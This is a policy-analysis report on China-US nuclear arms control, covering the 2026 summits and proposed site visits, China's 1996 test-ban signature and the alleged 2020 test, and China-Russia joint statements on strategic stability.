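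Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to build what the Chinese foreign ministry called a "constructive China-US relationship of strategic stability". According to Anadolu's *Trump, Xi at Beijing summit agree on 'new vision' of China-US ties*, Xi defined this as a relationship with cooperation as the mainstay, moderate competition, manageable differences and "promises of peace". This definition reflects the broad Chinese meaning of strategic stability and does not mention weapons. Xi also warned that the two countries could clash if they mishandled Taiwan.

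The White House used nearly the same phrase in a fact sheet but added that the relationship would be "based on fairness and reciprocity", according to Hindustan Times' *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit cites Iran agreement*. Most of the fact sheet concerned trade, including Boeing aircraft, farm exports, and new boards for commerce and investment. It did not mention Taiwan. In trade policy, "reciprocity" usually means that China should open its markets as much as the United States does. If the White House meant this, neither government was using "strategic stability" in the older American sense.

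Xi repeated his four-part definition when he visited Washington in September, as Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026) shows. By the end of the visit, the agreed formula had become "respect, fairness and reciprocity", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026), and the White House adopted the same three words. China has long demanded respect, which it normally takes to include respect for its position on Taiwan.

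The White House, quoted in Yeni Şafak's *US and China reach $30B tariff consensus*, also wrote that Trump had advocated nuclear arms-control talks among the United States, Russia and China. It presented this as Trump's wish but listed the formula on stability among the points the two leaders had agreed on. An American official told CNN that Xi "did not leave the door open" to a three-way agreement and pointed to the larger American and Russian arsenals.

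By September, the two presidents had publicly agreed to seek strategic stability but privately disagreed about nuclear limits. These positions were consistent only because "strategic stability" no longer referred mainly to nuclear weapons. In 2010, Obama's officials had offered China the term as a hint that they accepted China's ability to retaliate. Trump's officials adopted the Chinese version of the term, which doesn't settle whether the United States accepts that ability. During the September visit, the two governments also set up an official dialogue on AI, though they still had none on nuclear weapons.

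### The reported site visits

On 6 October 2026 CNN reported that American and Chinese officials had discussed visiting each other's nuclear facilities. Its report, carried in Scripps News' *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, described the discussions as informal and preliminary, and said they had taken place mostly on the sidelines of meetings of the five recognised nuclear powers. One source said China had raised the idea and that officials had discussed the American nuclear laboratories and their Chinese equivalents. The source added that Washington was also open to discussing visits to test sites.

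*Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that senior Chinese officials denied three days later that they had proposed the visits. CNN's claim that they had relied on a single anonymous source, and the Chinese officials were also anonymous, so it is impossible to say who is right. The accounts could both be partly true if a Chinese official mentioned the idea in conversation without instructions to propose it. The evidence that the two sides were talking at all is stronger, because American officials had separately told the Wall Street Journal about quiet contacts on China's buildup and on an alleged Chinese nuclear test.

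Washington's allegation that China carried out a nuclear explosion equivalent to about ten tons of TNT in June 2020 helps explain American interest in test sites. An explosion that small is very hard to detect from abroad, especially in a large cavern that muffles the shock. A visiting team with its own instruments might be able to confirm that a later experiment produced no nuclear explosion, but a tour of a laboratory could not show what happened in 2020. The Americans would need agreed equipment and repeated access, which is much closer to verification than to a courtesy visit. An American official told CNN that Washington was preparing a proposal on verifying the absence of low-yield tests and might present it to the five powers later in the year.

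The Shanghai news outlet Guancha interpreted the reports more narrowly. In *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性* (2026) ("US media: China and the US are discussing possible visits to nuclear facilities"), it wrote that any visits would serve understanding and trust and not mean that China had accepted a three-way negotiation. It noted that China had taken representatives of nearly 20 countries to a retired nuclear plant in Chongqing that March. Opening a working weapons laboratory would be a real change, because China concedes little by showing visitors a retired plant.

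Paul Dean, who once oversaw arms control at the State Department, told CNN that reciprocal visits would be "an extremely valuable confidence-building measure". Other former American officials suspected that Beijing had proposed the visits to create a pleasant atmosphere before a summit. The test allegation was also straining the discussions. On 8 October Christopher Yeaw, the American assistant secretary of state for arms control, repeated it at a United Nations event that several diplomats described as "confrontational".

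### The Shenzhen declaration

Trump, Xi and Putin met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen on 19 November. The official text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four numbered points. The first three cover United Nations reform, refined petroleum supplies and the immunity of state officials from international courts. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

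Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had already used the statement about nuclear war in 1985, and all five recognised nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022. The five also declared in 2022 that they wanted a world without nuclear weapons, which the Shenzhen text does not mention. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, points out that the five have held their own nuclear dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

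The three-way promise is new, though, and many observers had doubted that Xi would agree to nuclear talks at all, according to Tang's *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says* (2026). The day before the summit, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, wrote in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) that a leaders' commitment and clear directives to begin such dialogues would be a significant outcome. The three presidents made the commitment but published no directives, and they did not say when the talks would begin, who would lead them or what they would cover. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, and Wang Yi said only that the three countries would keep coordinating at working level, according to Reuters.

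Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that Xi also proposed regular high-level exchanges and a crisis-communication mechanism among the three powers. The proposal was more specific than anything in the declaration, and it came from the Chinese leader after years in which Americans had pressed reluctant Chinese participants to discuss crisis management. But the agreed text does not include it. A hotline is useful only if someone with authority to speak answers it, and China's preference for settling political disputes first has often made that uncertain.

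When Trump and Xi met separately that day, they agreed to draw up an action plan for their constructive relationship of strategic stability, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xi then discussed trade, drugs, migration and telephone fraud, and a plan on those subjects could succeed without addressing nuclear weapons.

Numerical limits remained much further away. In his published remarks at the summit, Xi called for the eventual destruction of all nuclear weapons but did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first, an omission the Arms Control Association noticed. It could have been a deliberate signal, but Xi had reportedly made the same demand in private only eight weeks earlier, and a short ceremonial speech is weak evidence that he had changed his mind.

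That morning, Trump told Fox News that when he asked the Chinese to stop building, they asked whether he would cut the American arsenal by 2,000 weapons. If this is accurate, it is the closest China has come to saying what it means by "drastic" cuts. Cutting 2,000 warheads from the military stockpile would leave the United States with about 1,700, still nearly three times as many as China has. The two governments could bargain over a number, but the only evidence for this one is Trump's recollection. He also said that a country needs only about ten weapons, but that deep cuts were "a hard thing to do for me".

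The next day he predicted that China would catch up with the United States within ten years. China would have to add about 310 warheads a year to match today's American stockpile in that time. By the Pentagon's estimates, it added about 100 a year between 2020 and 2024.

ECFR, drawing on an observation by Jeffrey Lewis, mentions that China might more easily accept New START's old ceiling of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China would probably stay below that number even if it loaded every launcher it has. The Pentagon counts about 550 Chinese launchers for intercontinental missiles, and China's six missile submarines carry another 72 missiles. All three countries could therefore promise to observe the ceiling without China giving up anything it has built. The drawback for Washington is that China could fill all its silos and put several warheads on some missiles without breaking the promise.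 Kimball proposes that all five powers freeze their long-range forces and add no warheads to them, which would restrain China more but preserve the American lead that Beijing objects to.

In December Kimball wrote that there were still no negotiations with either Russia or China. A promise to hold a dialogue is also easy to withdraw, and the dispute that ended the 2023 consultations, over US arms sales to Taiwan, is unresolved. After the May summit Trump described a possible multibillion-dollar sale as a "negotiating chip". If he approves it, Beijing will have the same reason to suspend nuclear talks that it gave in 2024.

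## China's signature of the nuclear test ban in 1996

On 24 September 1996 China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT). The treaty holds China and the United States to the same rule, but China gave up more by signing. The signature is the strongest case of China accepting a limit on its nuclear weapons, and so the obvious precedent for limits on AI. Eric Arnett of SIPRI called it a watershed in Chinese arms control policy, but China has accepted no comparable limit since. China has never ratified the treaty, and in February 2026 American officials accused it of testing in secret.

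### What the ban cost China

The treaty forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", however small. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, explains that the negotiators took this to cover any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction. Countries may still run computer simulations and "subcritical" experiments, which blow up a small amount of plutonium with conventional explosives without starting such a chain reaction. They may also build as many warheads as they like, so the treaty did not prevent China's recent buildup.

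A country that stops testing loses the ability to check that a new warhead design works. A designer who wants a smaller warhead has to change its core, and a computer can predict the result reliably only if earlier explosions have shown how similar cores behave. By 1996 the United States had carried out 1,030 tests, the Soviet Union and Russia 715, France 210, China 46 (45 according to Liang) and Britain 45, according to Gallagher's *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019). Britain had carried out about as few tests as China, but it also received American test data.

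The ban came at a bad time for China. In 1992 the US Congress imposed a moratorium on American tests and told the next administration to seek a treaty by 1996. China was then partway through a series of underground tests. It wanted to move from liquid-fuelled missiles in silos to solid-fuelled mobile ones, which would be harder to destroy but needed lighter warheads. It also wanted better protection against accidental detonation, and was considering putting several warheads on one missile, as the other four recognised nuclear powers already could.

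Gallagher cites experts from China's weapons laboratory and the PLA who thought that cutting the test series short hurt China more than the other nuclear powers. China also had fewer experienced designers, weaker computers and less money for inspecting its stockpile. *Implications of a Comprehensive Test Ban for China's Security Policy*, a Stanford University paper, likewise concluded that a ban would constrain China's programme most.

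### What China dropped and what it kept

Formal negotiations began in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. The conference works by consensus, so China could have held up a treaty there, but it had promised in October 1993 to help conclude one "no later than 1996". Zou Yunhua, a PLA senior colonel on the Chinese delegation, describes the negotiations from the Chinese side in *China and the CTBT Negotiations* (1998).

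Each nuclear power began by protecting its own arsenal. France and Britain wanted to be able to carry out safety tests "in exceptional circumstances", according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. China asked for an exception for "peaceful nuclear explosions", which might be used for mining or moving earth. Its ambassador, Sha Zukang, argued that a populous developing country short of energy and minerals could not give up a technology that might prove useful. The United States and the Soviet Union had already abandoned their own programmes after finding few economic benefits. Other delegations worried that a country could improve its weapons under the pretext of civil engineering, because a device for a peaceful explosion is practically the same as a bomb.

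*Unfinished Business*, a history of the negotiations published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, reports that most delegates expected China to trade its demand for an exception for peaceful nuclear explosions for something it needed more. They became less sure as China kept pressing the demand despite the damage to its prestige. China had proposed that only the recognised nuclear powers should carry out these explosions. India suggested also including any country that had already conducted one, which would have included India itself. Even Pakistan, which had close relations with China, opposed an exception.

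In June 1996 Sha said that China could accept a temporary ban on peaceful nuclear explosions, and Canada helped the Chinese delegation write a compromise. Under the compromise, a conference to review the treaty may consider permitting such explosions if a member asks. All the parties must agree at that conference and again at a second one to amend the treaty, so a single country can stop the process at either stage. This allowed China to say that it had kept the option open, while the other delegations could be fairly sure that no one would ever use it.

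China had also wanted the nuclear powers to promise not to use nuclear weapons first against one another, and it sent the other four a draft treaty on this in the month the negotiations began. It dropped the demand even though the United States still refused to make the promise.

During the negotiations, China opposed letting governments use their own intelligence to justify an inspection, because only a few countries had satellites and remote sensors good enough to collect it. China also wanted the international monitoring system to include satellites, but the United States, which had its own, considered this a needless expense. China lost on both points. It did better on the number of votes needed to send inspectors. According to the Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies (2026), an Indian think tank, China wanted to require approval from two-thirds of the treaty's 51-member Executive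 Council, or 34 votes. The treaty requires 30, halfway between China's proposal and a bare majority of 26.

According to Zou, China was tough on two issues to the end. It feared that other countries might use inspections for spying, and it demanded that every country able to test, including India, Israel and Pakistan, join before the treaty could take full legal effect. Russia and Britain also insisted on the second point. India had already warned that it would stay out, so the condition effectively gave it a veto. The final text requires 44 named countries to ratify, and thirty years later the treaty is still not in force.

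China helped to write the clause that has kept the treaty from taking effect. However, it began a moratorium on testing in 1996 without waiting for the treaty to enter into force, which counts against the cynical reading that it wanted credit for signing without the obligations. China has said that it will ratify as soon as the United States does, but the US Senate voted against ratification in 1999.

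China used the time before the ban for a last series of tests, which the Wisconsin Project's *China's Nuclear Update* (1999) says was meant to produce smaller and more powerful warheads. It carried out its final acknowledged test on 29 July 1996, a month after the compromise on peaceful explosions entered the draft treaty. On 10 September the United Nations approved the text by 158 votes to 3. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* notes that only the United States, the host country, signed before China.

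### Why China signed

During the talks, Alastair Iain Johnston used them to test whether Chinese officials had changed their view of the world. If they had learned to value cooperative security, they should be willing to give up tests that were useful to their weapons programme. If they were only adapting their tactics, they would cooperate enough to improve China's image but would not let the treaty stop them from building a more flexible deterrent. Johnston found that China now had a community of arms control experts, with links to the same foreign groups that had influenced Mikhail Gorbachev. On the evidence up to autumn 1995, he still predicted that China would not commit itself to a comprehensive ban in 1996 if the ban would prevent it from building such a deterrent.

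His prediction failed, but that does not prove the learning explanation right. Gallagher thinks China signed because the superpowers seemed to be moving towards ideas it had long held. In 1982 China had offered to stop testing, improving and producing nuclear weapons, and to join negotiations on reductions, if Washington and Moscow first halved their arsenals and stopped the same activities. By 1996 Washington and Moscow had agreed to large cuts and stopped testing, and she writes that they had "essentially met" the Chinese conditions.

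This explains why China could sign while still arguing for no first use and against intrusive inspections. But this view is generous to the United States, whose Department of Energy announced a programme of subcritical tests in November 1995. The announcement made other delegations less confident that the ban would stop the nuclear powers from modernising their weapons.

The new experts probably influenced how China negotiated more than its decision to sign. They could prepare working papers on monitoring and treaty law, which helped China compromise without conceding more than it had to. But Zou, who was one of them, does not claim that they changed the leadership's mind. She attributes the signature to China's support for abolishing nuclear weapons, its need for a peaceful environment in which to develop its economy, and its policy of retaliation only, for which it already had "an effective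 nuclear force". She also writes that China wanted to "adapt itself" to a trend towards international cooperation. As a serving officer, she was likely to give reasons that flattered the government, but the reasons she gives are still closer to adaptation than to learning.

Concern for reputation explains the timing well, but it was probably not China's main motive, because China kept testing after promising in 1993 to help conclude the treaty. After France's last test in January 1996, China was the only recognised nuclear power still testing, and it wanted developing countries to regard it as a responsible major power. A former Chinese negotiator recalled in China Daily (2014) that the United States also exerted "great pressure" on China.

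Non-nuclear states had long made a test ban their priority, and their opposition did much to defeat China's demand that the treaty allow peaceful nuclear explosions. As an explanation for China's signature, however, their pressure has a similar weakness, because India faced much the same pressure and refused to sign. One obvious difference is that India had exploded only one device, in 1974, while China had carried out 46 tests. Signing would have denied India the chance to develop a tested arsenal, which China already had.

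This suggests that China's progress in warhead design mattered a great deal. The compact warheads that Zhang describes in *The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapon Development and Testing* fit this explanation. The National Institute for Public Policy also quotes a US congressional committee's claim that China "may have" acquired secret American weapons codes, which would have made further tests less necessary. Yet China's own specialists said that the ban had cut short a planned series of tests, so they had not finished everything they wanted. According to Gallagher, officials decided that China could deter a nuclear attack without more tests. Even if they were right, China may have given up better weapons by stopping.

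China probably signed because its leaders thought they had enough test data and because continuing to test alone would have damaged the country's standing. They accepted a treaty that left the United States with about 22 times as many tests as China. This counts against the view that Beijing will reject any limit that preserves an American lead. The lead in test data was tolerable because a force meant only for retaliation does not need to match American designs. A cap on the number of warheads would be harder to accept if Chinese leaders doubted that enough of their warheads would survive an attack.

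Several of China's expectations proved wrong within a few years. It had hoped to work with American scientists on keeping warheads reliable without tests, but Congress would not allow it. It had also hoped that international pressure would bring India into the treaty, but India and Pakistan both tested in 1998. After the Senate rejected the treaty and the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, Gallagher writes, China saw that the American political system made the United States a less reliable partner. In 2019 she credited China with having kept its testing moratorium despite these setbacks.

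### The alleged test of June 2020

In August 2019 the State Department reported that China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018", but did not accuse it of breaking the treaty. Thomas DiNanno, the department's under secretary for arms control, made that accusation in Geneva on 6 February 2026. He said that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests and had prepared for others with yields in the hundreds of tons of TNT. According to TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*, he dated one such test to 22 June 2020. He also accused China of hiding its tests by "decoupling", the use of a large cavern to muffle the shock.

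China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and said that Washington was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. The ministry had some reason to suspect this, because on 30 October 2025 Trump had said that the United States, which last tested in 1992, would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. DiNanno recalled this statement just before he described the Chinese tests. The possible American motive is a reason to want independent confirmation of the evidence, though it does not make the evidence false.

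The public evidence is a magnitude 2.75 event recorded by a station in Kazakhstan about 450 miles from Lop Nur, China's test site. In NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), Christopher Yeaw says it was almost certainly "a singular explosion". Later that month he called it only a "probable explosion", according to the Star Tribune.

An explosion pushes rock outwards and produces mainly compressional waves, while an earthquake, in which rock slides along a fault, usually produces stronger shear waves. NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that watches for nuclear tests, found that the 2020 signal had the pattern of an explosion. It warned that natural earthquakes can look the same when only one good station has recorded them, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. The organisation that runs the treaty's monitoring network found two very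 small events twelve seconds apart and could not identify their cause. The network can detect explosions of about 500 tons or more, and both events were far below that. Yeaw spoke of a single explosion, which leaves the second event unexplained.

Decoupling an explosion in a cavity could make it look much smaller than it is. Liang cites a 2012 report from the US National Academies, which found that the most effective case on record, in a salt dome, had reduced the apparent yield by a factor of 70. It gave an expected factor of only 20 to 40 for rock such as the granite at Lop Nur. A 400-ton explosion there might therefore look like one of 10 to 20 tons. The tester could not be sure in advance how well the cavity would work, and would risk detection.

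According to the same report, explosions below 100 tons could help a country make its warheads safer or develop simple low-yield weapons. Explosions between 100 tons and 1 kiloton could help it improve its designs and validate compact warheads, which is close to what China gave up in 1996. If DiNanno is right, China has been quietly recovering some of the capability it gave up, and its signature is weaker evidence of restraint than it seemed. China has visibly resumed drilling and construction at Lop Nur, but this is weak evidence of nuclear explosions, because the United States also conducts subcritical experiments in tunnels at its old test site.

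An inspection would be the natural way to find out more, but the treaty allows inspections only after it enters into force, and neither China nor the United States has ratified it. Until it takes effect, both countries have only a general duty not to defeat its purpose (National Herald, *US official alleges covert Chinese nuclear test in 2020*).

American officials held quiet talks with China about the alleged testing on the margins of meetings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca, according to Kommersant's *WSJ* (2026), a Russian summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting. Besides the possible visits to test sites, they proposed radiation sensors and seismic instruments so that the United States could detect tests itself. On 30 September the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its detection of small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says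 it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes the experiment as an imitation of a decoupled test.

Better instruments would help more with future tests than with the one alleged in 2020. China would also have to agree to any instruments placed on its territory. In 1996 it worried that powerful countries would use international inspections to spy, and it would have more reason to worry about sensors that sent data to Washington.

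## China's joint statements with Russia on strategic stability

China has signed a definition of strategic stability with Russia but not with the United States. Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin issued statements devoted to the subject in June 2016, June 2019 and May 2025, and addressed it again in May 2026 in a longer statement on overall relations between their countries. Over the same decade, Chinese and American scholars could not agree on what the term meant.

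### The 2016 definition

In their joint statement of 25 June 2016, Xi and Putin complained that the rest of the world usually treated strategic stability as a purely military idea about nuclear weapons. They defined it as a condition of international relations, with a political part and a military part. Politically, they said, all countries should follow the United Nations Charter's rules on force and coercion, respect one another's legitimate interests in regional disputes, and stay out of other countries' politics. Militarily, they said, countries should keep their forces at the lowest level their security requires and avoid any buildup or alliance that others might see as a threat and feel forced to answer in order to restore the balance.

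The state newspaper China Daily explained the phrase "global strategic stability" to English-speaking readers in *全球战略稳定 (quánqiú zhànlüè wěndìng)* (2016), reporting the Chinese and Russian leaders' view that the older concept, centred on nuclear deterrence, was outdated. *中ロ「戦略的安定に関する共同声明」について* ("On the China–Russia joint statement on strategic stability") (Yamaguchi, 2025) contrasts this view with the American emphasis on crisis stability and arms-race stability. Yamaguchi, who works at Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, also sees a resemblance between China's political approach and the Soviet Union's.

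The military part of Xi and Putin's definition roughly matches what Americans mean by arms-race instability, in which one country's buildup forces others to respond. But Xi and Putin included alliances and made the test depend on what other countries perceive. By that test, Beijing could call a new American base in Japan destabilising even if it gave nobody a reason to strike first, and Washington could say the same of China's 350 new missile silos.

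### How the three texts differ

Xi and Putin confirmed the 2016 principles in a 2019 text, which their diplomats circulated at the UN with the *Letter dated 7 June 2019 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2019). The *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025), which the Chinese foreign ministry published in English, also refers to their earlier documents. Neither text contains a new definition of strategic stability, and they differ mainly in the threats and requests listed.

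| | June 2016 | June 2019 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | A condition of international relations, with political and military parts | Confirms the 2016 principles | Refers to earlier statements and stresses "equal and indivisible security" |
| Missile defence | American systems in Europe and THAAD in north-east Asia | "Unrestricted" global defences and the American exit from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Golden Dome |
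| Conventional strike | Long-range precision weapons, including the American Prompt Global Strike project | Not named | Precision weapons, alone or combined with nuclear weapons, in a first strike |
| Weapons in space | A growing threat that requires a treaty | The same, with American plans for defences in space | Golden Dome's orbital interceptors and the use of commercial satellites in wars |
| Forward-based missiles | Defensive systems only | An arms race after the American exit from the INF Treaty | Intermediate-range missiles near other nuclear powers, and similar missiles owned by American allies |
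| AI | Not named | Not named, but a general warning about new military technology | One sentence in favour of cooperation on military AI |
| Main requests | Keep forces to a minimum and avoid threatening buildups and alliances | Stop unrestricted missile defence, rely less on nuclear weapons and bring home those based abroad | Talk as equals, avoid military confrontation and respect one another's security interests |

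The INF Treaty banned American and Russian land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. "Indivisible security" is the principle that no country should make itself safer at another's expense.

The 2025 statement is the most technical. In it, Xi and Putin repeated a warning that Chinese experts had long given Americans, that an attacker could strike first and use its defences to stop "a radically weakened retaliatory strike". They also called the link between offensive and defensive weapons "one of the central and fundamental principles" of strategic stability. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 was based on the same reasoning. Chinese participants in the early unofficial talks had been reluctant to adopt Cold War ideas, but Xi has now signed a statement endorsing one of the most important. Beijing is therefore familiar with a narrower definition of strategic stability,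 although Washington would have to accept that its defences belong in the discussion.

In 2019, Xi and Putin asked nuclear powers to rely less on nuclear weapons, bring home those based abroad and bring the test ban treaty into force. By 2025, they had dropped these requests. In the meantime, Russia had invaded Ukraine and made nuclear threats, announced that it would station nuclear weapons in Belarus, and withdrawn its ratification of the test ban treaty. China still held all three positions, so it probably gave way to Russia on the wording. The two leaders still condemned "nuclear sharing", in which countries without nuclear weapons help prepare to use an ally's.

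These texts barely mention AI. Zhang Jun (2019), in *Working Together to Maintain Global Strategic Stability and Promote World Peace*, named it among the technologies whose military use was having severe effects. Zhang, then an assistant foreign minister, was explaining a statement that did not use the term. In 2025 Xi and Putin wrote that they needed to cooperate further on military AI, chiefly in a UN group of experts on autonomous weapons. They did not mention its use in nuclear command or in finding hidden missiles, although Chinese military researchers worry about AI being used to find missiles.

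### The statement of May 2026

Xi signed the 2026 statement with Putin on 20 May, a week after hosting Trump and agreeing with him to build a relationship of "strategic stability". *Xi and Putin warn against Trump's Golden Dome missile plans* (Lee and Wang, 2026) reports that Xi and Putin called Golden Dome a threat to global strategic stability and criticised the United States over the expiry of New START. Xi could sign both texts because he and Trump had used "strategic stability" to describe the whole relationship, while he and Putin applied it to a weapons programme.

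OSW (2026), a Polish state research centre on Eastern Europe, reports that China also endorsed freezing strategic weapons at the New START ceilings. This required no concession from Beijing, because the treaty had never applied to China. OSW gives more weight to the fact that China publicly endorsed, for the first time, the main elements of Russia's hostile policy towards Europe, including criticism of European plans to strengthen deterrence.

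Xi and Putin also expressed concern about Japan's stocks of sensitive nuclear material, according to *Россия и Китай призвали другие страны отказаться от «совместных ядерных миссий»* (2026) ("Russia and China urge other countries to give up 'joint nuclear missions'"), a report on a Russian military news site. They called on nuclear powers and their allies to abandon extended deterrence.

### Core interests as a condition

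In 2025 Xi and Putin wrote that efforts to reduce nuclear risks cannot last or be "truly effective" if one participant encroaches on another's core interests. Beijing counts Taiwan among its core interests, and Moscow would presumably say the same of Ukraine. They also wrote that preventing crises should take priority over attempts to "manage" confrontation.

Under the 2025 text, if the United States sold air-defence missiles to Taiwan while Washington and Beijing were discussing a hotline for their missile forces, the sale would remove the basis for the talks. China did this in 2024, when it suspended arms-control consultations with the United States over arms sales to Taiwan. An American official would probably think such a sale made the hotline more urgent, because a clash had become more likely.

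The Chinese and Russian position has some logic, because a country that is confident of controlling a crisis may be readier to start one, and a hotline does not resolve the underlying dispute. But the dispute over Taiwan may last for decades, and a false alarm could occur at any time. The American conception of strategic stability was designed for countries that expected to remain enemies. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences in 1972 while supporting opposite sides in Vietnam, and neither had to give up its allies first. Xi may not apply his condition strictly, since he agreed at Shenzhen to a three-way dialogue on reducing nuclear risks while the dispute over Taiwan was still unresolved.

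### What China and Russia have agreed in practice

In September 1994 China and Russia promised not to use nuclear weapons first against each other or aim strategic missiles at each other. They repeated both promises in their 2001 friendship treaty. In May 2026 Xi and Putin agreed to extend that treaty, according to Xinhua's *Joint Statement of the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2026), so the promises remain in force.

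China and the United States exchanged a similar targeting promise in 1998, and in the White House's *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022) all five recognised nuclear powers reaffirmed that they do not target one another. The promise on first use is more unusual because Russia had abandoned the Soviet Union's general no-first-use pledge the year before. A government can evidently renounce first use against China while keeping the option against everyone else. This was easier for Russia than it would be for the United States, because Russia had no allies that it protected from China with nuclear weapons.

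In October 2009 China and Russia made a more practical agreement, to notify each other of launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets. They extended it for ten years in December 2020. China still has no such agreement with the United States. It suspects the United States, but not Russia, of wanting to be able to disarm it.

Putin said in October 2019 that Russia was also helping China build a missile early-warning system, which would make it easier for China to launch its own missiles before an attack arrived. In November 2025 the two governments held consultations on missile defence. By then, China had gone sixteen months without resuming its arms-control consultations with the United States.

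The order of events supports the Chinese claim that nuclear cooperation follows political settlement. China and the Soviet Union fought on their border in 1969 and settled its eastern section in an agreement of May 1991, and the nuclear promises came three years later. Xi and Putin still cited the border agreement in their 2026 statement, according to the text in HK01's *中俄聯合聲明* (2026) ("China–Russia joint statement"). This is only one case, though, and the Soviet Union and the United States agreed on launch notices after settling few of their political disputes.

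### Doctrine, opposition or diplomacy

There is little sign that the definition in the joint statements restrains the two countries that wrote it, as one would expect if it expressed a shared doctrine. China's arsenal has more than doubled since 2019, although Beijing could argue that the lowest level its security requires has risen. Russia's conduct is harder to defend. It invaded Ukraine after signing a definition that begins with the UN Charter's rules on force. Putin announced the deployment of nuclear weapons in Belarus in March 2023, four days after he and Xi had called on nuclear powers to keep such weapons on their own territory.

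China and Russia appear to share the belief that missile defence combined with a first strike could take away their ability to retaliate. They have held this view for years because both face the same American forces. Ji Zhiye, a Chinese scholar whose commentary Peking University published, calls their stance consistent and coherent. But all three joint statements carefully limit their objections to global or unrestricted defences, which excludes the interceptors that Russia keeps around Moscow.

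More of the content opposes American programmes. Xi and Putin criticised THAAD in June 2016, two weeks before Washington and Seoul announced its deployment. They addressed the INF Treaty in 2019, as the United States was leaving it, and Golden Dome in 2025, months after Trump ordered plans for it. They named no Chinese or Russian weapon as a problem in any of the three texts. *The end of nuclear arms control?* (2025), from SCEEUS, a Swedish centre on Eastern Europe, observes that the two leaders blame the rising risk of nuclear conflict entirely on other nuclear powers, mainly the United States but also Britain and France.

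The texts also show ordinary diplomatic bargaining. In 2025 China got a paragraph against AUKUS, the military partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States, and a demand that Japan destroy the chemical weapons it abandoned in China. Russia got a long complaint about alliances near its borders, and China's support in an election to the executive council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. PISM's *A Strategic Partnership with Borders*, a Polish study of the two countries' official documents, finds that the passages on security cooperation have become more specific since 2023. Detailed language is still easier to agree on than a contract. The statement of May 2026 was nearly 10,000 words long, according to the Asia Society's *Putin Xi Summit Reveals Friction*, but Lee and Wang report that the same summit brought no apparent breakthrough on a gas pipeline the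 two countries had discussed for years.

Xi and Putin's three joint statements on strategic stability omit no first use, the centre of China's nuclear policy. This omission is the best evidence that their interests differ. The only comparable pledge in the statements is not to be the first to place weapons in space. Russia could hardly have agreed to no first use of nuclear weapons, because its doctrine allows nuclear use against a conventional attack that critically threatens its sovereignty. Since 2024 the doctrine has also explicitly covered Belarus, which is a form of the extended deterrence that both leaders condemn when the United States provides it.

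China's demand that the largest nuclear powers make deep cuts first is also missing, although the Chinese government repeated it in a white paper later in 2025. Russia has the world's largest inventory, so the demand applies to it as much as to the United States. Russian officials have said they will not press China to join arms-control talks, but that any talks beyond the United States and Russia should count British and French weapons. This suits China for now, because Britain and France are unlikely to agree, which makes the three-way negotiation Trump wants harder to start. If they did agree, China would be the only recognised nuclear power outside the talks, and staying out would mean refusing Russia as well as the United States.

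## Power, culture or politics: explanations of the failure to converge

China has signed nuclear agreements with Russia that it has not signed with the United States, although Russia has the larger arsenal. Any explanation of why Beijing and Washington have failed to converge has to account for this. Analysts have blamed China's weakness, its way of thinking about security, the political aims of its leaders, and the two countries' conflicting interests. All four probably played some part, but they imply different things about what China will do as it grows stronger.

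### China as the weaker side

A government that expects to be stronger later has reason to delay agreeing to arms limits. If both countries froze their stockpiles today, the United States would keep about six warheads for every Chinese one. If China first built up to 1,000 while the American stockpile stayed the same, a freeze would leave a ratio of less than four to one. This reason for delay disappears when China no longer expects the ratio to improve, perhaps because it is short of plutonium or because the United States has started building faster. So if weakness explains Chinese reluctance, Beijing should become more interested in limits as the gap closes, and most interested when it thinks the gap has closed as far as it will.

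The Soviet Union behaved roughly this way. Moscow rejected Lyndon Johnson's January 1964 proposal to freeze both sides' strategic missiles and bombers. The United States then had several times as many intercontinental missiles. A rapid Soviet buildup had nearly erased that lead by November 1969, when the two governments opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). They signed their first limits in 1972. But Washington had also begun work on a missile defence that Moscow wanted to stop, so catching up was probably not the only reason Moscow negotiated.

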